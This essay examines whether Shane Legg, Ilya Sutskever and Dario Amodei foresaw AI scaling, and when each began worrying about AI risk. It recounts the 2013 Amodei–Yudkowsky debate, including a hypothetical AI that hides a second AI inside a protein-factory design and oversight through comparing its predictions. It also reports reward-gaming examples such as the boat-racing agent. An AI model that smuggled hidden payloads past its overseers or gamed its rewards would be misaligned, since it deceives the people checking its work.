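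In the LessWrong interview, Legg was also asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding from one to another. DeepMind's Atari programs soon met the learning requirement, but it is much less clear when, or whether, a program managed the transfer well enough to meet his milestone.

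### Hardware, brains and the right algorithms

Someone could predict the right decade for AGI without foreseeing that scale would lead to it. Legg's 2009 post is the best evidence of whether he foresaw the role of scale, because he explained his reasoning in it.

Legg began with hardware. He had plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test in which the machine solves a large system of equations. He expected the trend to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, and Gwern logged the prediction on a website for tracking forecasts. This was a good forecast, given that it predicted growth by a factor of several hundred. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached about 4.4 × 10^17 on the test, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022.

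Legg also noticed the progress in graphics cards, which turned out to matter more than the supercomputers. A desktop computer with two high-end cards could perform around 10^13 operations per second, and he had read a paper in which weaker cards trained large deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network, about a hundred times faster than an ordinary processor. Less than three years later, researchers trained AlexNet on a similar pair of cards.

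But Legg concluded from these figures that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, whereas under the scaling hypothesis computing power is the scarce resource. "The main question is whether we can find the right algorithms," he wrote. Faster machines would help researchers search for those algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

He looked to the brain for the algorithms, because he thought it resembled "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Research on reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, impressed him most. Neuroscientists had found that the brain uses a form of it called temporal difference learning, which corrects a prediction of future reward a little at every step. When Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's system within ten years, they told him they already had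 a pretty good idea of how it worked. He saw each such finding as a hint that narrowed the range of designs AGI designers had to search.

Legg called the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception and much of thought, "the really tough nut to crack". He suspected that neuroscientists would help little with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would instead produce generative models (models that learn to produce data like their training data) powerful enough to do the cortex's job.

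The blogger Al Fin objected to the whole approach at the time in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. He argued that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster computers wouldn't lead to it and researchers would have to work without a solid template. Innovation of that kind usually takes longer than copying something that already works. His premise looks weaker now, because a language model is an algorithm and does much of what he thought needed a new paradigm, but his doubt about using the brain as a template has held up better.

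Looking back in a 2023 LessWrong answer, Gwern made a similar criticism. He wrote that half of Legg's forecast rested on extrapolating the growth of computing power, as Moravec and Kurzweil had done, and that this half worked. The other half rested on enthusiasm for the neuroscience of the 2000s, which seemed to be finally showing how the brain works. According to Gwern, most of DeepMind's later neuroscience-inspired research has long been forgotten or abandoned, and the transformer owes even less to the brain than most designs do.

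This is fair about the reinforcement learning but a little unfair about the cortex, where Legg had put his hopes in machine learning. A large language model is a generative model trained on sequences, and GPT-2 appeared within his ten years. Legg roughly anticipated this kind of model, but he was mostly wrong about which methods would produce it. The likely sources he listed included slow feature analysis and liquid computation, neither of which led to the transformer.

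### DeepMind and the weak version

According to TIME, Legg met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. The next year they founded DeepMind with Suleyman, aiming to solve intelligence by building AGI and then use it on humanity's other problems. Legg was betting on his own forecast by leaving academic research for a company whose goal he thought was fifteen to eighteen years away.

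It was a bet on the weak version of the scaling hypothesis, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes to DeepMind. Legg's 2009 post comes close to stating that version. He wrote that an AGI would have a reinforcement learning system, a component that acted as the cortex, and various other components. Researchers would have to find a workable algorithm for each, and growing computing power would make the search easier and the results stronger. Gwern later described the strategy in similar terms, writing that DeepMind only had to take advantage of the growth in computing power and combine its modules into something like Agent57.

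Some of what Legg said in those years comes closer to the strong version. On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk in London that ended with a scenario for the early 2020s. According to David Wood's summary, written two days later, research groups with promising brain-like designs would gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would be about a thousand times faster than a good desktop machine. An algorithm that was almost human-level on the desktop might then suddenly become superintelligent on the supercomputer. This is a dramatic argument from scale, but it applies only once somebody has invented the almost human-level algorithm. GPT-3 was surprising because scale alone took a plain text predictor so far before anyone had invented such an algorithm.

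Legg wasn't sure that even the last step, going beyond human-level AGI, would work. In the LessWrong interview, he thought it more likely that the people who understood a human-level AGI would scale it up than that the machine would improve itself unaided. He said "we just don't know" how quickly it would then progress. It might be very fast, or it might be impossible, because even theoretically optimal algorithms might show "strongly diminishing intelligence returns" on extra computing power. He was more open-minded about this than someone convinced of the scaling hypothesis would have been.

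DeepMind eventually embraced very large models. By September 2023, Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis, was preparing to release Gemini, reportedly its largest AI model yet. This was more than three years after GPT-3, so it counts as a late endorsement of the approach. Gwern saw the company's merger with Google Brain that year as a penalty for being slow.

Legg forecast that growing computing power would bring human-level AI in the 2020s, and he backed neural networks as part of the answer when few others did. He did not forecast that one simple design would be enough. He should rank first among the four for forecasting the date, but there is much less reason to rank him first for foreseeing GPT-3.

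### His warnings

Legg's 2009 London talk is important evidence that he worried about AI before he founded a company to build it. He gave it at Birkbeck College to about fifty people at a meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of the talk's 43 slides. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations per second, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms in the style of deep belief networks and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on brain-like AGI, but he predicted that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI, meaning a framework that keeps an AI safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

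"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term and the Singularity Institute's programme, so Legg plainly knew the institute's work and took its problem seriously. Wood thought it reckless to assume AGI would take longer than Legg expected. Legg's pessimism about the theory also seems justified, at least by his own later estimate. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended, so it was still unsolved when the scenario's date arrived.

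Legg spoke more bluntly to LessWrong in 2011, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The interviewer asked how likely human extinction was as a result of badly done AI. Legg said that if this meant extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Both figures are conditional on the AI being badly built, so his overall estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would have to be lower unless he thought that certain. He considered prolonged suffering unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

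He also wanted much more money for work on the risk, though he thought the obstacle was more cultural than financial. He expected serious study of the dangers to stay on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI might arrive within their lifetimes. But he thought greater awareness would also bring danger, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might be panicking in secret, and an arms race could follow.

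Legg kept raising the subject at DeepMind, where he led the technical safety team. He told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about AGI's timing and risks to see how they reacted, and that many found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. By 2023, though, he was more hopeful than many who had shared his worries. He argued that later work had dealt with many of the early difficulties, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not taken this into account.

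Legg's estimates for 2028 are a 50% chance of AGI and a 30% chance of having no solution. If these were independent, the chance of AGI without a solution would be 15%. They are probably not independent, since faster progress toward AGI leaves less time for safety research but may also provide better tools for it. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, interviewed for the same TIME article, thought the risks Legg acknowledged were reason enough to halt development.

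### His quarrel with the friendly AI programme

Legg shared the Singularity Institute's fear of AGI but disagreed with its plan. In 2009, before DeepMind existed, he published a blog post on how to fund safe AGI. He wrote that, "from the outside", the institute seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system could produce anything safe. He compared this to betting on a single, highly constrained horse, and thought it would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, as a venture capital company does, and drop those that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. When one team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

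According to a post on the blog Nintil from May 2016 or earlier, Legg had also believed about ten years before that he had sketched a proof that provably friendly AI was impossible, but the sketch turned out not to be solid. His doctoral thesis does prove a related result, that any program able to predict a very wide range of sequences must itself be complex. It also proves that mathematical analysis cannot discover the most powerful predictors, because of Gödel's theorem that any given system of proof leaves some truths unprovable. Nintil inferred that the first superintelligence would probably emerge from tinkering, and that a similar proof might rule out a guarantee of friendliness. A commenter, jsevillamol, pointed out that it might be impossible to prove that a design is powerful but still possible to prove that, if it is powerful, it is safe.

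By 2011 Legg was making a more practical argument. When LessWrong asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. He thought researchers could usefully consider some theoretical issues in advance, but they didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so any abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". One reader replied that understanding a range of designs is not the same as building one, and that researchers could check that a range was safe before exploring it. Legg's view has held up better for neural networks, because most of the safety work on them has needed networks to study. But his critics mainly feared that people who waited for a nearly finished AGI before concentrating on safety might have very little time left, and nothing since 2011 has ruled that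 out.

### The three rules applied

Legg's quarrel with the institute does not disqualify him as an AI risk thinker. People inside the AI risk community also disagreed about its methods, as Steinhardt did in 2013, and the rules cover only fear and association. Whether he counts depends more on which of his acts the rules are applied to.

If the relevant event is Legg's original forecast, the strict rule automatically excludes him, because he dates the forecast to 1999, the year before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. The prior-concern rule also excludes him, since he is not known to have expressed fear that early, and an optimist wrote the book that gave him the idea. The same goes for his decision to begin a doctorate in 2003.

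The founding of DeepMind in 2010 is a better case for membership. Legg had given his Halloween talk the year before, so he easily passes the prior-concern rule, and the talk can't have been advertising for DeepMind, which did not yet exist. The strict rule is a closer call, but on balance he fails it. The Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute had awarded him a $10,000 prize, he argued about timelines with people like Shulman, and he spoke about Friendly AI to transhumanists. But accepting a prize from the institute is not the same as working for it, and he described his view of it in 2009 as one from the outside. A reader who takes "wrote within the community" loosely could still let him in. Yudkowsky's help in connecting DeepMind with Thiel, which Hagey describes, doesn't change this, because people on good terms can make introductions without belonging to the same movement.

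The ever-concerned rule admits him without difficulty.

The case for crediting the AI risk community with Legg's foresight therefore rests on DeepMind, which was a bet on the weak version of the scaling hypothesis. His more impressive achievement was his forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, which he took from a futurist's book and a hardware trend at least ten years before his Halloween talk. As far as the dated statements show, Legg expected human-level AI before he began to fear it. Someone who believes AGI will arrive around 2025 has good reason to start worrying after learning that nobody expects to have a theory of how to make it safe by then.

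## Ilya Sutskever's scaling bets and the date of his concern about risk

Legg published dated predictions that anyone can check. Sutskever isn't known to have published any before 2020, and his reputation for foresight comes from what he chose to build.

### AlexNet

When Sutskever began his doctorate, the popular way to train a deep network was one layer at a time. In 2010 James Martens, a fellow student at Toronto, devised the Hessian-free optimizer and used it to train all ten layers of a network together from scratch. In an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded early in 2020, Sutskever remembered thinking "this is it".

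He had an argument for why ten layers might be enough. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, and neurons are so slow that each can fire only about ten times in that period:

100 milliseconds ÷ 10 milliseconds per firing ≈ 10 steps

The brain must therefore recognise a cat in about ten successive steps, with many neurons working at once in each. One layer of an artificial network performs one such step, so if an artificial neuron is roughly as useful as a real one, some ten-layer network must be able to recognise cats too. The argument shows only that such a network exists, but Martens's result gave Sutskever a reason to think that training could find it.

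He had told the same story in August 2015 to Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, adding that he had seen the argument in a paper from the early 1980s. In both interviews he was looking back, already knowing that he had been right. But the two accounts agree, and they explain an experiment that he certainly ran.

Sutskever says his main doubt was whether he would have enough computing power. Then Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students, wrote very fast code for training image networks on graphics cards, and he, Sutskever and Hinton tried it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network, AlexNet, won the 2012 competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

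One of Sutskever's reasons for betting on scale was shaky. He relied on a theory that a network won't just memorise its examples if it has fewer parameters than data, but AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs. He expected to make up for this by adding altered copies of the images, and in 2020 he called the theory "very incomplete".

The bet required some months of a student's time and two graphics cards. It showed that large networks could beat every rival at recognising labelled images, and led to a company, DNNresearch, and a job at Google in 2013.

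### The translation network and the talk

At Google, Sutskever worked on translation with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes how one network read an English sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, from which a second network wrote the French. The researchers built in almost no assumptions about language. Their system scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a conventional system built from tables of phrases scored 33.3. Sutskever risked little on this project, since trying such things was his job, but he extended his method to a field where people had spent decades encoding their knowledge of grammar and vocabulary.

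When he presented the work at a conference in December 2014, he made the much larger claim that success was guaranteed with a big enough network and enough labelled data. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto repeat the phrase, along with the claim that a big ten-layer network can do anything a human can do in 0.1 seconds. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that Sutskever and a fellow speaker expressed the same confidence about perception at an early talk, but admitted that the excitement rested on experiments rather than theory.

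This is the closest Sutskever came to a forecast in those years. It would be false if large, well-trained networks kept failing at some task of quick perception. But he set no date, and the argument doesn't cover tasks that take a person longer than a moment, such as writing an essay or proving a theorem.

It also depended on labelled data, whereas GPT-3 learned by predicting unlabelled text. When Beyer asked about learning without labels, four months before OpenAI began, Sutskever called it "mysterious". He said he couldn't even say what researchers wanted from it, and he thought nobody had yet found an important application where it made a profound difference. But he was sure that understanding it would bring an explosion of new applications, and that the explanation was right under everyone's noses.

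Sutskever's prediction about attention, a mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others, was closer to being right. He told Beyer that any really smart system would surely have it, two years before Google researchers built the transformer around it.

### OpenAI

Sutskever confirmed in court on 11 May 2026 that he had turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists his pay as about $1.9 million, so he gave up about $4 million a year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to offer, so in 2015 he could hardly have counted on the stake he now holds, which is worth roughly $7 billion.

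OpenAI also worked on games and robots in its early years and began its GPT series only in 2018, so joining it was not in itself a bet on large language models. By 2020, OpenAI was making what *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls a "startup-like bet" that it knew an important secret. Gwern thought that training on text would have worked earlier, but that it needed more data and computation than anyone would risk until a few believers obtained several million dollars' worth.

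In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast released on 8 May 2020, about three weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Sutskever marvelled that neural networks "keep getting better" as you make them larger. The remark about "conviction" that Gwern quotes comes from the same interview, but Sutskever was explaining the past success of AlexNet rather than making a prediction about GPT-3. He was fair to the people who had lacked conviction, saying that neural networks were not the best method for practically anything before 2012 and that it was "pretty rational" to conclude they were going nowhere.

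### What a builder's bet can show

A forecaster can attach a probability to a claim, as Legg did. A bet doesn't reveal one. Someone who gives up C for a chance p of gaining V comes out ahead on average whenever

p × V > C, or p > C / V

If Sutskever valued success at OpenAI a hundred times as much as the income he gave up, a chance of success just over 1% would have been enough for him to leave Google. He could therefore have left either confident that OpenAI would succeed or believing that it would probably fail.

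Builders also help to make their own bets come true. Sutskever believed that large networks would work and then spent years getting them to work. An equally confident but less able engineer might have failed, so AlexNet is evidence of his skill as well as his foresight. But no amount of conviction would have helped if large networks had been unable to learn. Builders have much more influence over when something happens than over whether it is possible, so a successful bet is better evidence of foresight about possibility than about timing.

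Failed bets are harder to see than successful ones. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that a "top-down belief" sustains him when experiments contradict him. He forms it by looking for beauty, simplicity and the right inspiration from the brain. Without it, a researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea is wrong or the program has a bug. The advice is sensible, but a researcher whose idea is wrong can hold the same kind of belief and keep debugging for years. Vicarious, founded in 2010, bet on designs that copied the brain more closely than AlexNet did, and few people now cite its founders for their foresight.

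When people assess Sutskever's record, they seldom count his hunch about self-play, in which programs learn by competing with one another. Self-play had interested him because it needs computing power but no data. He told Patel that its traditional form had turned out too narrow and was good mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy.

There is still a good case for giving more weight to a bet that takes up years of a researcher's career than to a blog post. An author can write a post in an evening, publish several that point in different directions, and later draw attention to the one that came true. Sutskever worked on the same idea for a decade, moving from photographs to translation to text of every kind, and that record is hard to attribute entirely to one lucky guess. His choices also reveal more than most forecasts do about which method he trusted, because he had to pick one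 to build, whereas Legg named several algorithms that might do the work of the cortex and could be wrong about most of them without much consequence.

However, a costly bet is strong evidence that a person believed something, but much weaker evidence that he had good grounds. In Sutskever's case, the costly bet was also not the precise one. AlexNet was a precise test of whether large networks would work, but it cost him little. Leaving Google cost him millions, but he was backing a new laboratory whose aims went well beyond scaling. Together, the bets show that he believed in large neural networks very early and for definite reasons, but not that in 2012, or even 2015, he expected scale alone to produce general intelligence.

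### When he first voiced concern

The earliest known sign of Sutskever's concern about risk is his signature on an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates the letter to 11 January 2015. The Institute lists "Ilya Sutskever, Google, AI researcher" among the signatories. The Google affiliation implies that he signed before he left for OpenAI that December.

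Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of DeepMind also signed, but so did Peter Norvig and other Google researchers with no history in the AI risk community. The letter's published text, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), concludes that research on making AI robust and beneficial is "both important and timely", and nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time it went to press. Someone who worried only about unreliable self-driving cars could have agreed with every word. Sutskever's signature therefore shows that he thought safety research was worthwhile, but not whether he feared a catastrophe.

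Sutskever's statements soon became more pointed. In December 2015 he and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's founding announcement, which warned that the damage from human-level AI, if people built or used it incorrectly, was as hard to imagine as the benefits. In January 2016 he emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, and progress became very sudden, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to its goal. He was responding to a blog post by Scott Alexander, a writer from the LessWrong circle, so by then he was at least dealing with that circle's arguments. OpenAI released the email in 2024 to defend itself against Musk, and no doubt chose it with care, but Sutskever wrote it in 2016 for a private audience.

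By 2019, Sutskever was voicing his concern about AI risk in public. In the documentary *iHuman*, he said a powerful AI might treat people the way people treat animals when they build a highway, without hating them but without asking their permission.

The founders' later accounts of why they started OpenAI are less useful for dating Sutskever's concern. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Musk testified at the trial of his lawsuit that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI and had wanted a counterweight to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's mission was larger than its nonprofit structure, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

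These are mostly recollections after ten years, by people with billions of dollars at stake. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages, and Sutskever's fortune depended on OpenAI, which Musk was suing. The judge had told the lawyers not to turn the case into a trial of AI's dangers. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't show what Sutskever feared in 2015. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI doesn't show this either, because Altman was explaining a joint decision and not Sutskever's reasons.

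### Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Sutskever and Leike wrote in their announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, so Sutskever was clearly concerned about the risk by then.

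Four months later he helped dismiss Altman. His testimony was mainly about Altman's honesty, although people often describe the dismissal as a revolt over safety. According to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", and he thought such conduct was bad for any grand goal, including safe AGI. He changed sides within days because he feared the company would collapse. He left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team shortly afterwards. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he still considered the team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term".

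He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion in April 2025. He told Patel that with AGI "the whole problem is the power". Even a system with a sensible goal might produce results people dislike if it was powerful enough and pursued the goal single-mindedly. He hopes companies will build AI that cares about sentient life, and he would like some limit on the power of the strongest systems, though he doesn't know how to impose one.

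### His doubts about scaling

In the same interview, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought another age of research was beginning, "just with big computers". The supply of training text is finite, and he did not believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

His deeper complaint was that language models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which they also learn well. He therefore inferred that the brain has some better general way of learning, which AI researchers have yet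 to find. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. Soon afterwards he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing.

Sutskever still deserves credit for foreseeing that large networks would become much more capable than his colleagues thought, but he no longer expects the current kind to reach AGI. He has not moved to Gwern's weak version of the scaling hypothesis either, because he is looking for one better principle of learning, not a collection of modules. Anyone who cites his early conviction as a reason to expect AGI from more computing power should also mention that he now disagrees.

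Sutskever's new position suits his business. Safe Superintelligence has less money than its largest rivals, so it needs ideas to matter more than hardware, just as OpenAI once needed scaling to work. The position will also be hard to refute, because he accepts that models will keep improving and that their makers may earn "stupendous" revenue.

This has not made Sutskever less worried. He told Patel that a system's grasp of human values is fragile, and suggested that this might be another case of unreliable generalisation. If so, the weakness that limits today's models would also make powerful ones hard to trust.

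### The three rules applied

Under the prior-concern rule, the answer depends on which of his bets is at issue.

| Bet | Known statements of concern before it | Prior-concern rule |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | None | Fails |
| Translation network, 2014 | None | Fails |
| Joining OpenAI, December 2015 | Open letter of January 2015 | Doubtful |
| Large language models, 2018–2020 | OpenAI's announcement and the email of January 2016; *iHuman* before GPT-3 | Passes |

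The third row is doubtful because the letter was so mild. An earlier and clearer statement may yet turn up, and would settle the question in his favour. The founding announcement doesn't settle it, because it appeared at the same time as he made the bet.

Under the strict rule, Sutskever doesn't count for any of these bets. He signed a letter that Yudkowsky also signed and answered an argument from a LessWrong writer, but he is not known to have worked or written within the AI risk community before any of the bets. If OpenAI is treated as part of that community from its founding, he could count for the language models, but so would everyone else who worked there. He easily counts under the ever-concerned rule.

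Even the prior-concern rule only weakly connects Sutskever's foresight about scaling with his concern about risk. He traced his belief in large networks to Martens's 2010 experiment and an argument about the speed of neurons. The experiment came about five years before he is known to have put his name to any statement about AI safety.

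## Dario Amodei's scaling bet and his place in the AI risk discussion

Amodei met the AI risk community before he had a job in AI. On 27 October 2013, when he was still a biophysicist at Stanford, he, Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky argued at length with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, about whether MIRI had the right strategy.

MIRI introduced the three visitors in its write-up as "additional members of the effective altruism community". Amodei might not have chosen that label, but he already knew the institute's work. Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell and later married Amodei's sister Daniela, opens Open Philanthropy's edited transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's choices.

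### The argument with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky described an AI that has learned to make people happy and can at first do so only by making them smile. Once it becomes powerful enough, it covers everything with smiling faces instead. Amodei thought this would be a very strangely written AI. To make people smile, it would need a detailed model of what causes smiles, which in ordinary life is much the same as what causes happiness. He found it odd that anyone would give a brittle goal to a machine with such a subtle picture of the world. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would do it knowingly. The programmers would have seen only that the machine had produced happiness the last ten thousand times, while the machine understood the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well.

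Amodei then suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make some crippling mistake about how the world works. If so, an AI that worked at all would have some tendency to be safe. Yudkowsky replied that although an AI has to work in order to be safe, it can work and still be unsafe. False beliefs tend to get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but wanting paperclips doesn't make an AI's predictions fail.

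They also disagreed about "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. Amodei and Steinhardt found such a system relatively plausible. Yudkowsky guessed that an oracle without goals would take fifty years longer to develop than a friendly AI. Amodei didn't insist that an oracle have no goals. He found it hard to imagine a system that never weighed alternatives and chose among them, but thought it might do so internally while aiming only to print an answer on a screen. Yudkowsky said this made no sense to him.

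Amodei's main safeguard was to look inside the AI. Yudkowsky imagined people asking an AI for a way to cure malaria and getting a design for a protein factory that also contains the seed of a second AI, labelled as something like an efficiency enhancer. Amodei thought people would catch this because they could ask the first AI to predict what would happen with and without the suspicious part, and the two predictions would diverge at some point. Yudkowsky doubted that people would understand the answers, but he conceded that if friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to see into. Amodei called this the linchpin of their debate.

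Nobody at the meeting argued that larger neural networks would lead to AGI. Yudkowsky thought neural networks had "lost", and distinguished them from the newer deep belief networks, which he considered more transparent. Steinhardt corrected him, saying that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". Amodei deferred to Steinhardt's knowledge of the field. Amodei supposed that somebody, probably Google, might match the human visual cortex in ten or twenty years. That timeline was cautious for a year after AlexNet, though he offered it as a hypothetical rather than a forecast.

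It is harder to tell whether Amodei feared a catastrophe. He agreed that a paperclip maximiser was logically possible. When Yudkowsky imagined an oracle predicting that tiny machines would consume the Earth if people switched it off, Amodei said they should switch it off anyway. But he never said how likely he thought such disasters were, and he mostly argued that the problem was easier than MIRI thought. He also expected outside help, pointing out that NASA took asteroids seriously. He believed that DARPA, the American military research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns.

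### How his 2013 views have aged

Gwern wrote in 2023 that these views had aged badly. As he read them, Amodei had expected neural networks to have no particular goals, or goals that people could easily align. Amodei also thought it would be easy to build networks that merely looked things up in databases and performed transparent logical steps on the results. Gwern found it ironic that the head of Anthropic had held these views.

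The criticism is partly unfair, because the database and the logic were Steinhardt's example. He said that Amodei found such a system plausible, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be easy.

Another reader replied to Gwern that language models had turned out more oracle-like than people expected. Gwern disagreed, because nothing inside a language model resembles looking up facts in a database. Even a model's written reasoning can mislead, since the model can still reach the right answer after someone inserts errors into it. But by "oracle" the reader meant only an AI that answers questions and doesn't act. In that sense, the chatbots of 2023 were much closer to what Amodei had found plausible than to what Yudkowsky had expected. Something much like a goal-free oracle arrived before friendly AI, while Yudkowsky had expected such oracles to come half a century after it.

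Developers soon connected the question-answering models to tools and trained them to carry out long tasks. henryaj describes a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the attacker used an AI agent. Amodei was right that a useful question-answerer was possible, but having one has done little to stop people from building more dangerous systems.

Amodei's confidence about understanding how models work internally has held up less well. In 2023 he told Patel, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he did not know what happens inside a model when it learns to add. The model might have a weak circuit that grows stronger, or one that works badly and improves. He hoped that mechanistic interpretability would eventually explain it.

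Amodei had also moved closer to Yudkowsky's view on values. He told Patel that a model trained to predict text learns facts, but that the task doesn't determine what it should value, so he didn't expect good values to emerge from scale. This is close to what Yudkowsky had told him ten years earlier, when Amodei was looking for a connection between an AI system working well and being safe.

### Speech recognition

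Amodei told Patel that he had always wanted to study intelligence. Around 2005 he read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early writing, and decided that the AI of the day was nowhere close to what they described. AlexNet persuaded him that something was starting to work. He joined Andrew Ng's group at Baidu in late 2014 to work on speech recognition, he told Fridman in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

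Amodei thinks he was lucky in his assignment at Baidu. A postdoc has to make a name by inventing something clever, but Baidu just wanted the best possible speech recogniser and gave him plenty of data and graphics chips. He tried the most obvious experiments, adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more data. He saw very consistent patterns and, as a newcomer, didn't realise that others weren't thinking this way. Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* credits him with helping to lead the resulting project, Deep Speech 2.

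At first he assumed that the pattern was specific to speech. Shortly before OpenAI began, he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and that an engineer's job was mostly to remove obstacles. Over the next two years he saw the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics. Many people thought robotics was a counterexample, because robots hadn't improved much. Amodei thought the robots lacked only data, since the pattern held within whatever data they had.

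Baidu's researchers reached a similar conclusion after Amodei had left. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues published a study of networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four fields, error fell along a power law as the amount of training data grew, so multiplying the data by a given factor always cut the error by the same proportion. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't seem to make it steeper. Researchers could therefore arrive at the scaling laws through ordinary machine learning work, without any worry about catastrophe.

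### Safety research

Amodei moved to Google, where he worked on language and safety. In 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Steinhardt, Olah and others, including Paul Christiano, whose ideas had come up repeatedly at the MIRI meeting. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement, the paper outlines five ways machine learning systems can act dangerously without their designers intending it. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess to earn the reward for a clean room. It might do badly at tasks that people can't check often enough, try dangerous experiments while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one it trained in.

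Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example combines two of these problems: a machine satisfies the letter of its reward, and a change of circumstances makes this disastrous. Three years after calling the example strange, Amodei was asking other researchers to study both problems. Soon afterward, in December 2016, he and his colleague Jack Clark described a real case of the first problem. A program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game had learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

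"Concrete Problems" also tested advice that Amodei had given MIRI in 2013, when he urged Yudkowsky to explain in plain English why a problem mattered, because academics were clever enough to formalise it themselves. Yudkowsky expected that he would need to solve at least half of any problem before he could hand it over to them. The paper's influence suggests that Amodei understood academics better, though it helped that the paper presented the problems as engineering faults and kept superintelligence in the background.

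By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, and people interested in AI risk were seeking him out. jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, wrote that he wanted to talk to Amodei as a machine learning researcher who was worried about AI risk. Amodei told him that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems, and that people could do it like any other machine learning research. Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, lists a paper Amodei had just written with Christiano, Legg and others on training programs from human preferences. In this method, people compare examples of a program's behaviour, and the program learns to do what they prefer. Developers later used it to turn language models into helpful assistants.

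### The "Big Blob of Compute"

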